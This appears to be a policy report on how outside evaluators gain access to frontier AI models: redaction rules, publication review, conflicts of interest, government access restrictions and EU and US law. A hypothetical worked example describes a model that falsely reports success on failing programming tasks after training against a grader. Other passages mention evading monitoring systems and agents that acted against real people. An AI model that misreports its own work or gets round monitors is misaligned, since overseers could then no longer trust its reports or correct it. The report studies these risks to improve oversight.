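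The agreement for METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

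METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Readers could not check this result because Anthropic had removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Judging whether the acceleration will continue depends largely on that analysis.

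Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He added that the study began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it. The heavy redactions are therefore not evidence that Anthropic breaks its promises to tier 3.

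Access to an unredacted report can be valuable even when much of it stays secret. Anthropic's public report in August stated that AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but only readers of both versions could tell how close its estimate was to a factor of two.

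Apollo's agreement has a different protection. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is good, but it has no one to enforce it, and a lab that dislikes a finding can usually point to something confidential in the evidence. The two sides could name a lawyer or a retired official in advance, with permission to see the disputed passage and decide within a week whether it fits one of the agreed categories.

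Redaction notices can be incomplete as well. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sorted redactions partly by how much they mattered to its conclusions. It acknowledged that several interesting details supporting its key claims were redacted without a note in the text or a qualification in its redaction summary. It also set a high bar for objecting to redactions, to maintain good relationships with the companies. Readers could therefore learn about the redactions METR thought important, but not about every redaction.

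### Publication

The *Frontier Risk Report* provides a useful model for review before publication. METR sent the participating companies a draft one week before the planned date and told them it was a notice, not a request for approval. After they commented, METR made small corrections and added information. A week gives a lab time to find errors or secrets left in the draft, and a fixed date keeps the review from delaying publication indefinitely.

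A longer delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness in the lab's defences. If METR finds a way around a monitoring system, publishing the method immediately would help an attacker or a misbehaving model. The lab should be able to delay publication of those details until it has fixed the flaw, up to an agreed maximum of perhaps 90 days. The evaluator could publish its overall judgement in the meantime.

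Informal pressure is harder to limit. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though no clause required them to. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The researchers stood by their findings and told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction. An agreement could make such influence easier to see by requiring the developer to put all comments in writing and letting the evaluator publish them with the report, after removing any secrets.

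### Payment, conflicts of interest and withdrawal

According to its page on recommended assessments, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies provide access and tokens. It can afford this because of donations, and in August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Few other evaluators could raise that much, so a ban on payment would leave most of the work to METR. If a lab does pay, the agreement should fix the fee in advance, make it due whatever the evaluator finds, and let the evaluator publish the amount, none of which requires the lab to reveal secrets.

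Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially and operationally independent and to hold no equity in the labs they evaluate. Strict operational independence is nearly impossible, since an evaluator can't assess an unreleased model without the lab's cooperation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

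A conflict of interest can also develop after the work has started. Thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but takeover talks during an assessment would give the assessor a strong reason to please the lab, as would job offers to the assessor's staff. The agreement should require both sides to disclose such talks and to remove anyone involved from the assessment.

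The labs worry more about conflicts with their competitors. Reuters reported that they were discussing a rule against evaluators working at two labs at once. The rule would reduce the chance that someone carries a training method from Anthropic to OpenAI, even unintentionally. Applying it to whole organisations would be damaging, because METR has agreements with both companies and readers benefit when the same evaluator can compare them. Applying it only to individuals who have seen the most sensitive material, for about six months, would protect the secret and do much less harm.

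Either side should be able to end the arrangement. The lab may have to cut off access within minutes if somebody steals a researcher's login, and an evaluator may want to leave if it can't do honest work. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR offered companies a "silent exit option", which let them drop out without a public announcement. This was probably a reasonable concession to get four competitors to join a pilot. In a permanent programme, the same option would let a lab leave whenever the findings looked bad, and readers would see only the companies that had stayed. A better clause would let the lab stop access immediately, let both sides announce that the arrangement has ended, and preserve the evaluator's right to publish what it has already found.

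### How the clauses bear on the publication dispute

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One of the two sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

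The labs have good reason to fear for their trade secrets. An embedded evaluator may learn which experiments failed, which would save a competitor months of work, and device policies can't stop the evaluator from remembering it. This risk justifies confidentiality rules, limited redaction and restrictions on moving to a competitor, but not control over the evaluator's conclusions. Anthropic evidently agrees in METR's case, since it gave up its veto while granting METR more access than anyone else.

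Redacted evidence is the harder case, because a finding about risk may rest on a trade secret. The November publications only partly support critics' suspicion that a lab will use redactions to hide bad news. Anthropic removed most of the important evidence, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still includes the conclusion that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. If Anthropic could suppress any unwelcome finding, it would probably have removed the conclusion about the threshold.

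The critics have a stronger case about who chooses the questions and the people. Both labs select their evaluators, and neither company's arrangements change that. Korbak objected that embedded auditing only works if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Mikita Balesni, another of the fired researchers, described auditors negotiating for small improvements in access weeks after Altman had promised them employee-like access. Both men have a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support them because each OpenAI assessor has a specific job and none can read Slack.

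More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter in which evaluators set out minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. OpenAI told NPR in response to critics that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It is right that embedded evaluations have no standards of their own, but according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), AEF-1, a general standard for third-party evaluations, already covers independence, access and transparency, so the labs had a standard they could build on.

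### A worked example: a training method that seems to cause deception

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic trains an unreleased model with a new method that rewards it when an automated grader finds no faults in its reports. An evaluator gives the model 400 programming tasks on which the tests fail. The model claims success on 36 of them, while a checkpoint from before the new training claimed success on 4. The difference is too large to be chance, but other parts of the training changed at the same time, so the method is only the likely cause.

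Each tier affects both how much the evaluator can find out and how much it can publish.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator can probably establish | The model hides failures, if this falls within the assigned task | The behaviour appeared after the new training, if Anthropic shares the records | The likely cause, from training records and conversations with the engineers |
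| What it can publish | Whatever Anthropic approves, which may be nothing | The finding, with any redactions Anthropic makes | The same, with better evidence behind it |
| How readers learn that something is missing | Anthropic approves a sentence about it, or an announced review never appears | The evaluator objects in public | The evaluator objects in public |

An evaluator in the third tier may be able to determine the cause. If Anthropic lends it enough computing power, it can train two small models that differ only in the new method and give both the same tasks. The results would be another secret to protect, because they show how well the method works.

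It is unclear whether Anthropic could redact the method under the upper two tiers. A training method isn't customer data, legal advice or part of the architecture, so METR could describe it if Anthropic could redact only those three categories. But press accounts may give only examples of what Anthropic can remove, and Anthropic counts training information as commercially sensitive material it can't publish. The agreement should settle this before anyone finds such a problem, because afterwards each side will know which reading suits it.

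Even if the agreement lets Anthropic redact a training method, the evaluator could still publish the finding in a notice like this: "One training method appears to make the model hide failures more often. Anthropic removed the description of the method and our measurements. Our conclusion depends on both." Readers would then know that there is a problem, that it comes from training, and that they are taking the evaluator's word for it. Anthropic has already published a similar disclosure. It had a Claude model review its assessment of Claude models and published the criticisms, The Next Web reported. The reviewer disclosed that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, which it considered among the most informative about alignment, and argued that the company could have published a more abstract version. Although the reviewer had an obvious conflict of interest, readers learned from it that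 the incident existed.

Giving the number of redactions also helps. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR had seen five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report. A count doesn't reveal what the passages contain, but it lets a journalist or a legislator ask about each of them. Some redactions are hard to describe without giving away the secret, as METR found in November. In such cases the notice might have to refer only to "a finding about training" and state how much the conclusion depends on it.

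Other labs may be using a similar method without knowing what it does, so the same fault could remain in several models if nothing is made public. The agreement could let the evaluator confidentially warn a government testing body, which could then look for the behaviour in other companies' models without passing on Anthropic's method.

In the first tier, readers might learn nothing from a review, because Anthropic could withhold approval and the evaluator might not be free to explain why the review never appeared. Anthropic could fix this without giving up its right of approval by announcing each review when it starts, with its subject and the date on which either the report or a notice of refusal will appear.

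## When a government limits who may see the model

A government can stop access even when a lab and its researchers have agreed on every term. The US government limited access to frontier models several times in 2026, once through a binding order and otherwise through requests that the labs were free to refuse, at least legally.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse, while Mythos is available only to chosen partners. AWS (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 "with its full cyber and bio capabilities retained". In June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI and a few other organisations had been able to examine the previous generation of both models before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

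On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. According to tbreak, its announcement added that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The release was much narrower than that of Mythos 5, which had roughly 200 partner organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute didn't have Mythos 5.1. The Financial Times, cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

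On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's unnamed sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that an unnamed British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The report is credible because officials of both governments confirmed it, but the wording and date of the request are not public.

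Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two labs had launched two days before Politico's report. Neither company publicly confirmed that it had complied.

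It is also uncertain whether the request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision. The Telegraph reported that it does, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, and Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government fits that account. But Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation. UK AISI's pause of its highest-risk cyber evaluations, which came after Mythos 5 agents acted against real people in July, may also have mattered. UK AISI resumed most of its work only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic may have seen little point in sending Mythos 5.1 to a tester that couldn't run the most relevant tests, though nobody has publicly given this as a reason.

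On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the restriction. Trump's representatives and both labs did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said publicly that the UK had worked with the US government to retain early access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as "very confident" that the institute could test the latest generation of models, but he also warned that countries relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

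UK AISI has since published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both ran with their safeguards disabled, so the institute still receives versions that ordinary customers can't use. It isn't clear whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute plans to run other companies' models on the same test, which would show whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its most capable versions.

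### Nationality, government status or the model itself

METR, an American nonprofit, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, while UK AISI, a foreign government agency, reportedly had to wait for the American review. Because the two differ in both nationality and government status, the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. An export order in June shows that nationality alone was enough to exclude someone then, because it applied to foreign nationals in private companies, including Anthropic's own staff.

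It did not always exclude British testers, however. In the same letter about Mythos 5.1, de Zoete wrote that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. OpenAI had rated that model Critical in cybersecurity, so British testers weren't simply limited to safe models.

British testers could also use Fable 5.1, like anyone else, on the day Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to Americans. They lost safeguards-off access to a model that was already on sale.

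The senior official told Politico that an American review first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI's early work on Astra could be consistent with that policy if US agencies had finished their own review first. The policy fits less well with Anthropic's account that the US government, UK AISI and private testers all attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The known cases look more like decisions about individual models than a settled rule, and nationality was a major factor in some of them.

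### How CAISI and UK AISI obtain models

Neither institute can require a lab to hand over a model. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, relies on voluntary agreements with developers, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which have since been updated, and added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

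UK AISI likewise tests models by agreement with their developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Britain has no legal powers over AI models like the EU's, so the institute's access depends on the labs' cooperation and, since September, on the US government's permission.

The US government has been trying to make its own access to models more regular. An executive order in June promised a voluntary process in which labs would share models with the government 30 days before a broader release. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, but later that month OpenAI executives told reporters that the voluntary process did not exist yet. In August, officials met the companies to finalise a security review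 that would apply only to closed models (TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026)).

### From requests to export controls

A government can influence access in several ways, and the lab is free to refuse only some of them.

| Means | Can the lab refuse? | Known use on a model the public could not yet use |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Yes, at a political cost | GPT-5.6 in June; reportedly the models held back from UK AISI in September |
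| Testing agreement | Yes | Pre-release tests by CAISI and UK AISI |
| Procurement condition | Yes, if it can do without government customers | None publicly known |
| Export control | No | Mythos 5 in June, which only partners could use |
| Classification of information | No | None publicly known |

In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch. OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

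The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that, according to two people who spoke to CNBC, the government now also dictates which organisations get early access to the strongest models. The White House calls the programme voluntary, and an official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That may be legally correct, but a lab that has already received an export order has good reason to doubt that the next request is optional.

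The threat of losing government business makes it harder for a developer to refuse a government's request to limit who sees a model. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted the company. By May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies work around the label (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). It was also considering making the Pentagon test models used by federal, state and local governments (Axios, *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). Neither measure determines which outsiders may study an unreleased model.

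On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days, and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm article on Mondaq, calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

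The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in California as exporting it to that person's home country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that the rule can affect evaluations even when the model itself isn't controlled. A test of chemical or cyber abilities may produce controlled technical information, which the lab would be releasing to whoever runs the test.

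According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter ordering the suspension gave no details, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found that other public models could discover the same minor flaws. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

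The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic worked with the government on a better system for blocking such attempts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to collaborate on future releases, so a dispute about two existing models gave the government some influence over unreleased ones.

**Classification.** The government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls, such as test questions about weapons. Only people with clearance may then see it. This could keep a foreign researcher out of part of an evaluation even if the model itself is not restricted.

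METR's August security update treats models with "government restrictions on access" as sensitive but does not name the restrictions. The update describes METR's measures as of 30 July. By then the public knew about the June export order and the limits on GPT-5.6, which METR had tested before its release. Those are the most likely candidates, though METR may have meant the phrase as a general category. The request about UK AISI did not become public until late September.

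### The case for a national first look

A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software endangers a country's systems as soon as the wrong person gets hold of it. If the government sees the model first, it can warn operators and have the worst flaws fixed before more people have access. The senior official gave this reason for the September request.

UK AISI's results support the premise. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a hardened simulation of a company's network, in a median time of 15.4 hours and at a cost of $168. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the model broke in on the first attempt. The simulation had no human defenders, the institute had turned off some Windows protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better start than intended. Even so, a country would reasonably want a few weeks to prepare for attackers who have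 such a model.

Problems with a tester's own setup can also be a reason to limit access. After UK AISI's July incident, a government could reasonably have asked the institute to fix its test environment before it received a more capable model, although no official is reported to have given this reason.

All this supports a review before anyone outside the lab has the unsafeguarded model. The case for a review is weaker once American companies are using that model every day, as they were with Mythos 5.1, because each company also adds a way for the model to leak. The government would then have to explain why a British agency is a greater risk than an American company.

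### The case against

The most predictable drawback is delay. Under the June order's timetable, a lab would share a model 30 days before release. If the American review took 20 of those days, British testers would have ten left, or about seven working days. Charnock and colleagues regard 20 working days as the minimum even for their lowest level of access. Letting both institutes test at the same time would give each the full 30 days, and any serious finding would still arrive before release.

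Testing by one country alone also misses more flaws. Suppose American testers would find a given flaw 70% of the time and British testers 50%, independently. The Americans alone would miss it 30% of the time, but both teams would miss it only 15% of the time. Real teams share methods, so the gain would be smaller. But UK AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates these models, and it builds tests that others don't have.

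Nationality rules also exclude experts inside the United States. Just Security cites a 2023 estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers based there were born or educated abroad. It recommends vetting people according to the damage they could do. Most staff would only have their legal status checked and their names compared with sanctions lists. Anyone who queries unreleased models or runs weapons-related tests would also be asked about foreign contacts, and the few who can move weights or disable safeguards would face a stricter review. This addresses the risk of espionage more directly than a ban on foreigners, since an American can also work for a foreign state.

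A government can also present a political aim as a security measure, and this harm is the hardest to measure. The senior official began the explanation by saying "they're American companies", which concerns ownership more than risk. The planned review of closed models would exempt open ones, which any foreign government can download. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the June order may be an early sign of a wider "securitising" of AI development. The September restriction ended after British lobbying, and neither government has publicly explained what had changed in security terms.

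None of this proves that the security concern was a pretext. Britain also has its own political interest in the institute, which its prime minister has used to promote the country as an "honest broker" on AI. But because the request was informal, outsiders have no written reasons to judge it by.

A national review is no substitute for outside research either. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and concentrates on national security. She argues for a network of independently funded institutes that would publish their results. If only the government could review a model before release, questions outside its remit would go unexamined.

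There is a good case for a first look when the look is short, has a written reason and covers only the dangerous version of a model. The September request reportedly had no public deadline or criteria.

### A worked example: a team in London and California

In a hypothetical case, a San Francisco lab approves four researchers from a private evaluator to test an unreleased model's cyber abilities with its safeguards off. An American and a German on a work visa are in California, and another American and a Briton are in London. A week into the test, the US government objects. The effect on each researcher depends on the form of the objection.

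| Researcher | Request to keep the model from testers abroad until a US review | Licence requirement like the one in June |
|---|---|---|
| American in California | Continues | Continues |
| German in California | Continues | Stops until licensed |
| American in London | Waits for the review | Unclear |
| Briton in London | Waits for the review | Stops until licensed |

An American researcher in London is a difficult case because accounts of the June order differ. Anthropic described a ban on access by foreign nationals, which wouldn't affect this researcher. Just Security describes a licence requirement that also covered exports to every destination, and logging in from London could count as an export.

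If the objection is only a request, the lab can refuse, comply in full, or offer a compromise such as pausing the London accounts for two weeks. If the Commerce Department imposes a licence requirement, the lab has to obey and can then apply for licences, each covering one person. The British government can lobby Washington, as Narayan did, but it can't order the lab to restore access. The evaluator decides whether a smaller team can still do honest work, and must keep restricted transcripts from reaching the excluded members, because forwarding them from California could be an export.

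The agreement should have prepared for this in six ways:

- The lab asks the government to put its objection in writing, with the legal basis, the people and model versions covered, and an end date. It shows this to the evaluator unless the law forbids it.
- The lab suspends only the access that an order covers. If it chooses to comply with a request, it records that as its own decision.
- The evaluator stores transcripts separately for each site and logs who reads them, so that it can cut off one group without stopping the other.
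- The lab pays for licence applications and extends the test by the time lost.
- The excluded researchers can still send in test questions. The team in California runs them and, after a legal check, returns scores without the transcripts.
- The evaluator may publish that a government restriction reduced its team, and which questions it could not answer as a result.

The lab and the evaluator could also have avoided part of the problem by assigning the work differently. Prompts designed to produce weapons-related information carry the greatest export risk, so the lab should have obtained legal advice and any necessary licences before foreign members ran them. The London researchers could have started with less sensitive questions, such as whether the model reports its own failures honestly.

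The lab should also decide in advance whether it would release the model if the test were unfinished. Otherwise, a government objection could remove half the evaluators without delaying the launch.

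## When a law or public commitment requires access

A government can also force a developer to grant access. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to let outside experts examine a model, and can fine it for refusing. The American measures mostly require developers to describe their safety procedures or have an auditor check them, which the auditor can often do without running an unreleased model.

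### The EU's power to examine a model

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Stricter rules apply to the most capable ones, which the Act classifies as models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Act's current text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows the office to evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the company complies. The office may also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of scientists. In both cases it must first consult a board of national representatives. It can begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's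 own tests and safeguards, but it doesn't have to.

Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. It lets the Commission demand the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The access can match or exceed what the lab's own employees have. As written, these powers go further than METR's placement at Anthropic, where the architecture stays off limits.

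The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision must list the components, the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The decision can also set a minimum speed, which matters for enclaves and for interfaces that return internal signals, because a lab could otherwise comply by providing a connection too slow to use.

One provision conflicts with security. The Commission may require the lab to turn off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. As with zero data retention, the lab could then miss a stolen login, and the regulation doesn't require anyone else to keep the logs.

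### Outside experts, confidentiality and fines

The European Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. Its July regulation requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI company, and any contracts the expert has had with such a company over at least the previous 12 months.

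The rule on contracts could count against the most experienced candidates. METR and Apollo Research have agreements with labs, and few other groups have examined a closed frontier model in depth. The Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so it could still appoint either group. If it treated every access agreement as a conflict of interest, it would be left mostly with academics who have never worked inside a lab.

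Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert "has in place or has access to" information security protocols. A small university group could therefore qualify by working in a shared secure facility. But the regulation does not specify a certificate or RAND security level, so the Commission has to decide case by case how much security is enough for a set of weights.

Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission can end the appointment of any expert who fails to protect it. Article 78 of the Act also requires the authorities to request only the data they strictly need, to protect it, and to delete it when they no longer need it. The July regulation extends these duties to the experts.

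A lab that fails to provide access risks a fine under Article 101. For a company with worldwide annual turnover R, the maximum is

max(0.03 × R, €15 million),

so the percentage determines the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission first has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer, which may run to 50 pages. It has five years to impose the fine. A new request for access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

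The Commission can also act against the model itself. Possible measures include restricting its sale, withdrawing it and recalling it, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by SpringLex.

### The Code of Practice and "appropriate" access

An order under Article 92 is exceptional. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers routine testing of new models. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign that summer, but the Commission can order an evaluation whether or not a company has signed.

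Under the Code, signatories should have qualified outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests, and must give the evaluators appropriate access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", and that the Code doesn't specify what any of these involves. They propose matching the three phrases to their three Access Levels, so black-box access would count as best practice and white-box access as more innovative. This interpretation is plausible, but it doesn't bind the AI Office or the labs.

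A standard based on current practice also depends on what the labs choose to allow. If no lab lets outsiders read activations, that access remains "innovative", and a lab can refuse it and still meet the standard. The other labs would find it harder to call their own access state of the art if one lab allowed it for every new model.

The Code requires evaluators to have suitable information security protocols and to agree to protect confidential information. In return, the company may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without permission, so zero data retention is the default.

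A company may go without outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if an early search found nobody qualified. The second exception gives the company considerable discretion, because the company is the first to judge whether an evaluator's security is good enough. A lab that required METR's level of security could reject nearly every university group and report that it had found no one. The AI Office could question that conclusion, but perhaps only after the model was on sale.

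### Models that stay inside the lab

These rules apply less clearly to models that a company never releases to the public. The Act covers general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. According to one of its recitals, a model that a company uses only for internal processes also isn't covered, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

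The rules partly cover models that are being developed for the market. Signatories to the Code commit to assessing risks and protecting the weights throughout a model's life, including during development, and outside evaluators will normally test the model before its release. It is much less certain that the Commission could order an evaluation of a model that its developer doesn't plan to sell, such as the one Anthropic disclosed in August.

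The recital's exception leaves room for argument. If a lab uses an internal model to write the code for its commercial products, the Commission could argue that the model is essential to a service. The lab would answer that its engineers could write the code themselves. No court has settled this question, which matters because METR's work on internal agents suggests that some of the risk arises before release. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

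### What the American state measures require

Five state measures often come up in discussions of outside scrutiny, but they regulate different things. The entries for SB 813 and AB 1405 describe the bills as introduced in 2025.

| Measure | Main requirement | Does it give outsiders an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents | No |
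| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar publication duties; developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| California SB 813 | Private bodies that the state approves may certify AI systems; developers with a certificate get a stronger defence in civil lawsuits | Only if the certifying body insists on it |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest; people can report an auditor's misconduct | No |
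| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Not necessarily, since auditors can do much of their work from records |

SB 53 leaves the choice of evaluators to the developer. A large developer has to explain in its framework how it uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, and disclose in its release reports how much they were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that fact.

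The Californian law goes further than the EU's in another respect. The framework must cover risks from internal use and the security of unreleased weights, and large developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state. They can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Few access agreements between labs and evaluators require this.

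SB 813 and AB 1405 would work better together. Because SB 813's certificate would help a company in court, developers would look for an undemanding certifier. AB 1405's rules on auditors' conflicts of interest would make such a certifier easier to challenge.

Illinois's yearly audit requirement is the strongest of the five, but its schedule doesn't match how labs work. Between two audits, a lab could train a model in February, use it internally all spring and replace it in the autumn. The auditor could check afterwards whether the lab had followed its procedures, but couldn't test the model before anyone used it.

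### Auditing procedures and testing the model

An audit of procedures checks whether a lab did what it promised. Suppose the lab's policy requires a biology test with the filters off before every release. The auditor can read the policy, find the record of the test, and confirm that the right manager signed it. None of this requires access to the model, and the main security risk is that the records leak.

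An evaluator with access to the model can repeat the lab's test. If somebody had mistakenly left a filter on during the original test, the lab's records would show a reassuringly low score, but the evaluator would get a much higher one. If a manager had instead seen the correct score and approved the release anyway, the auditor could find that in the minutes, but the evaluator might never learn of it.

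Reviewing a lab's policies and testing its model can both miss some faults. When Anthropic's biological-weapons filters failed to run on its contractors' conversations, neither reading the policy nor testing the model through the ordinary API would have revealed the problem. Finding it required sending a test prompt by the route the contractors used. A law that requires an audit should therefore specify whether the auditor may test the lab's live systems.

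### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times).

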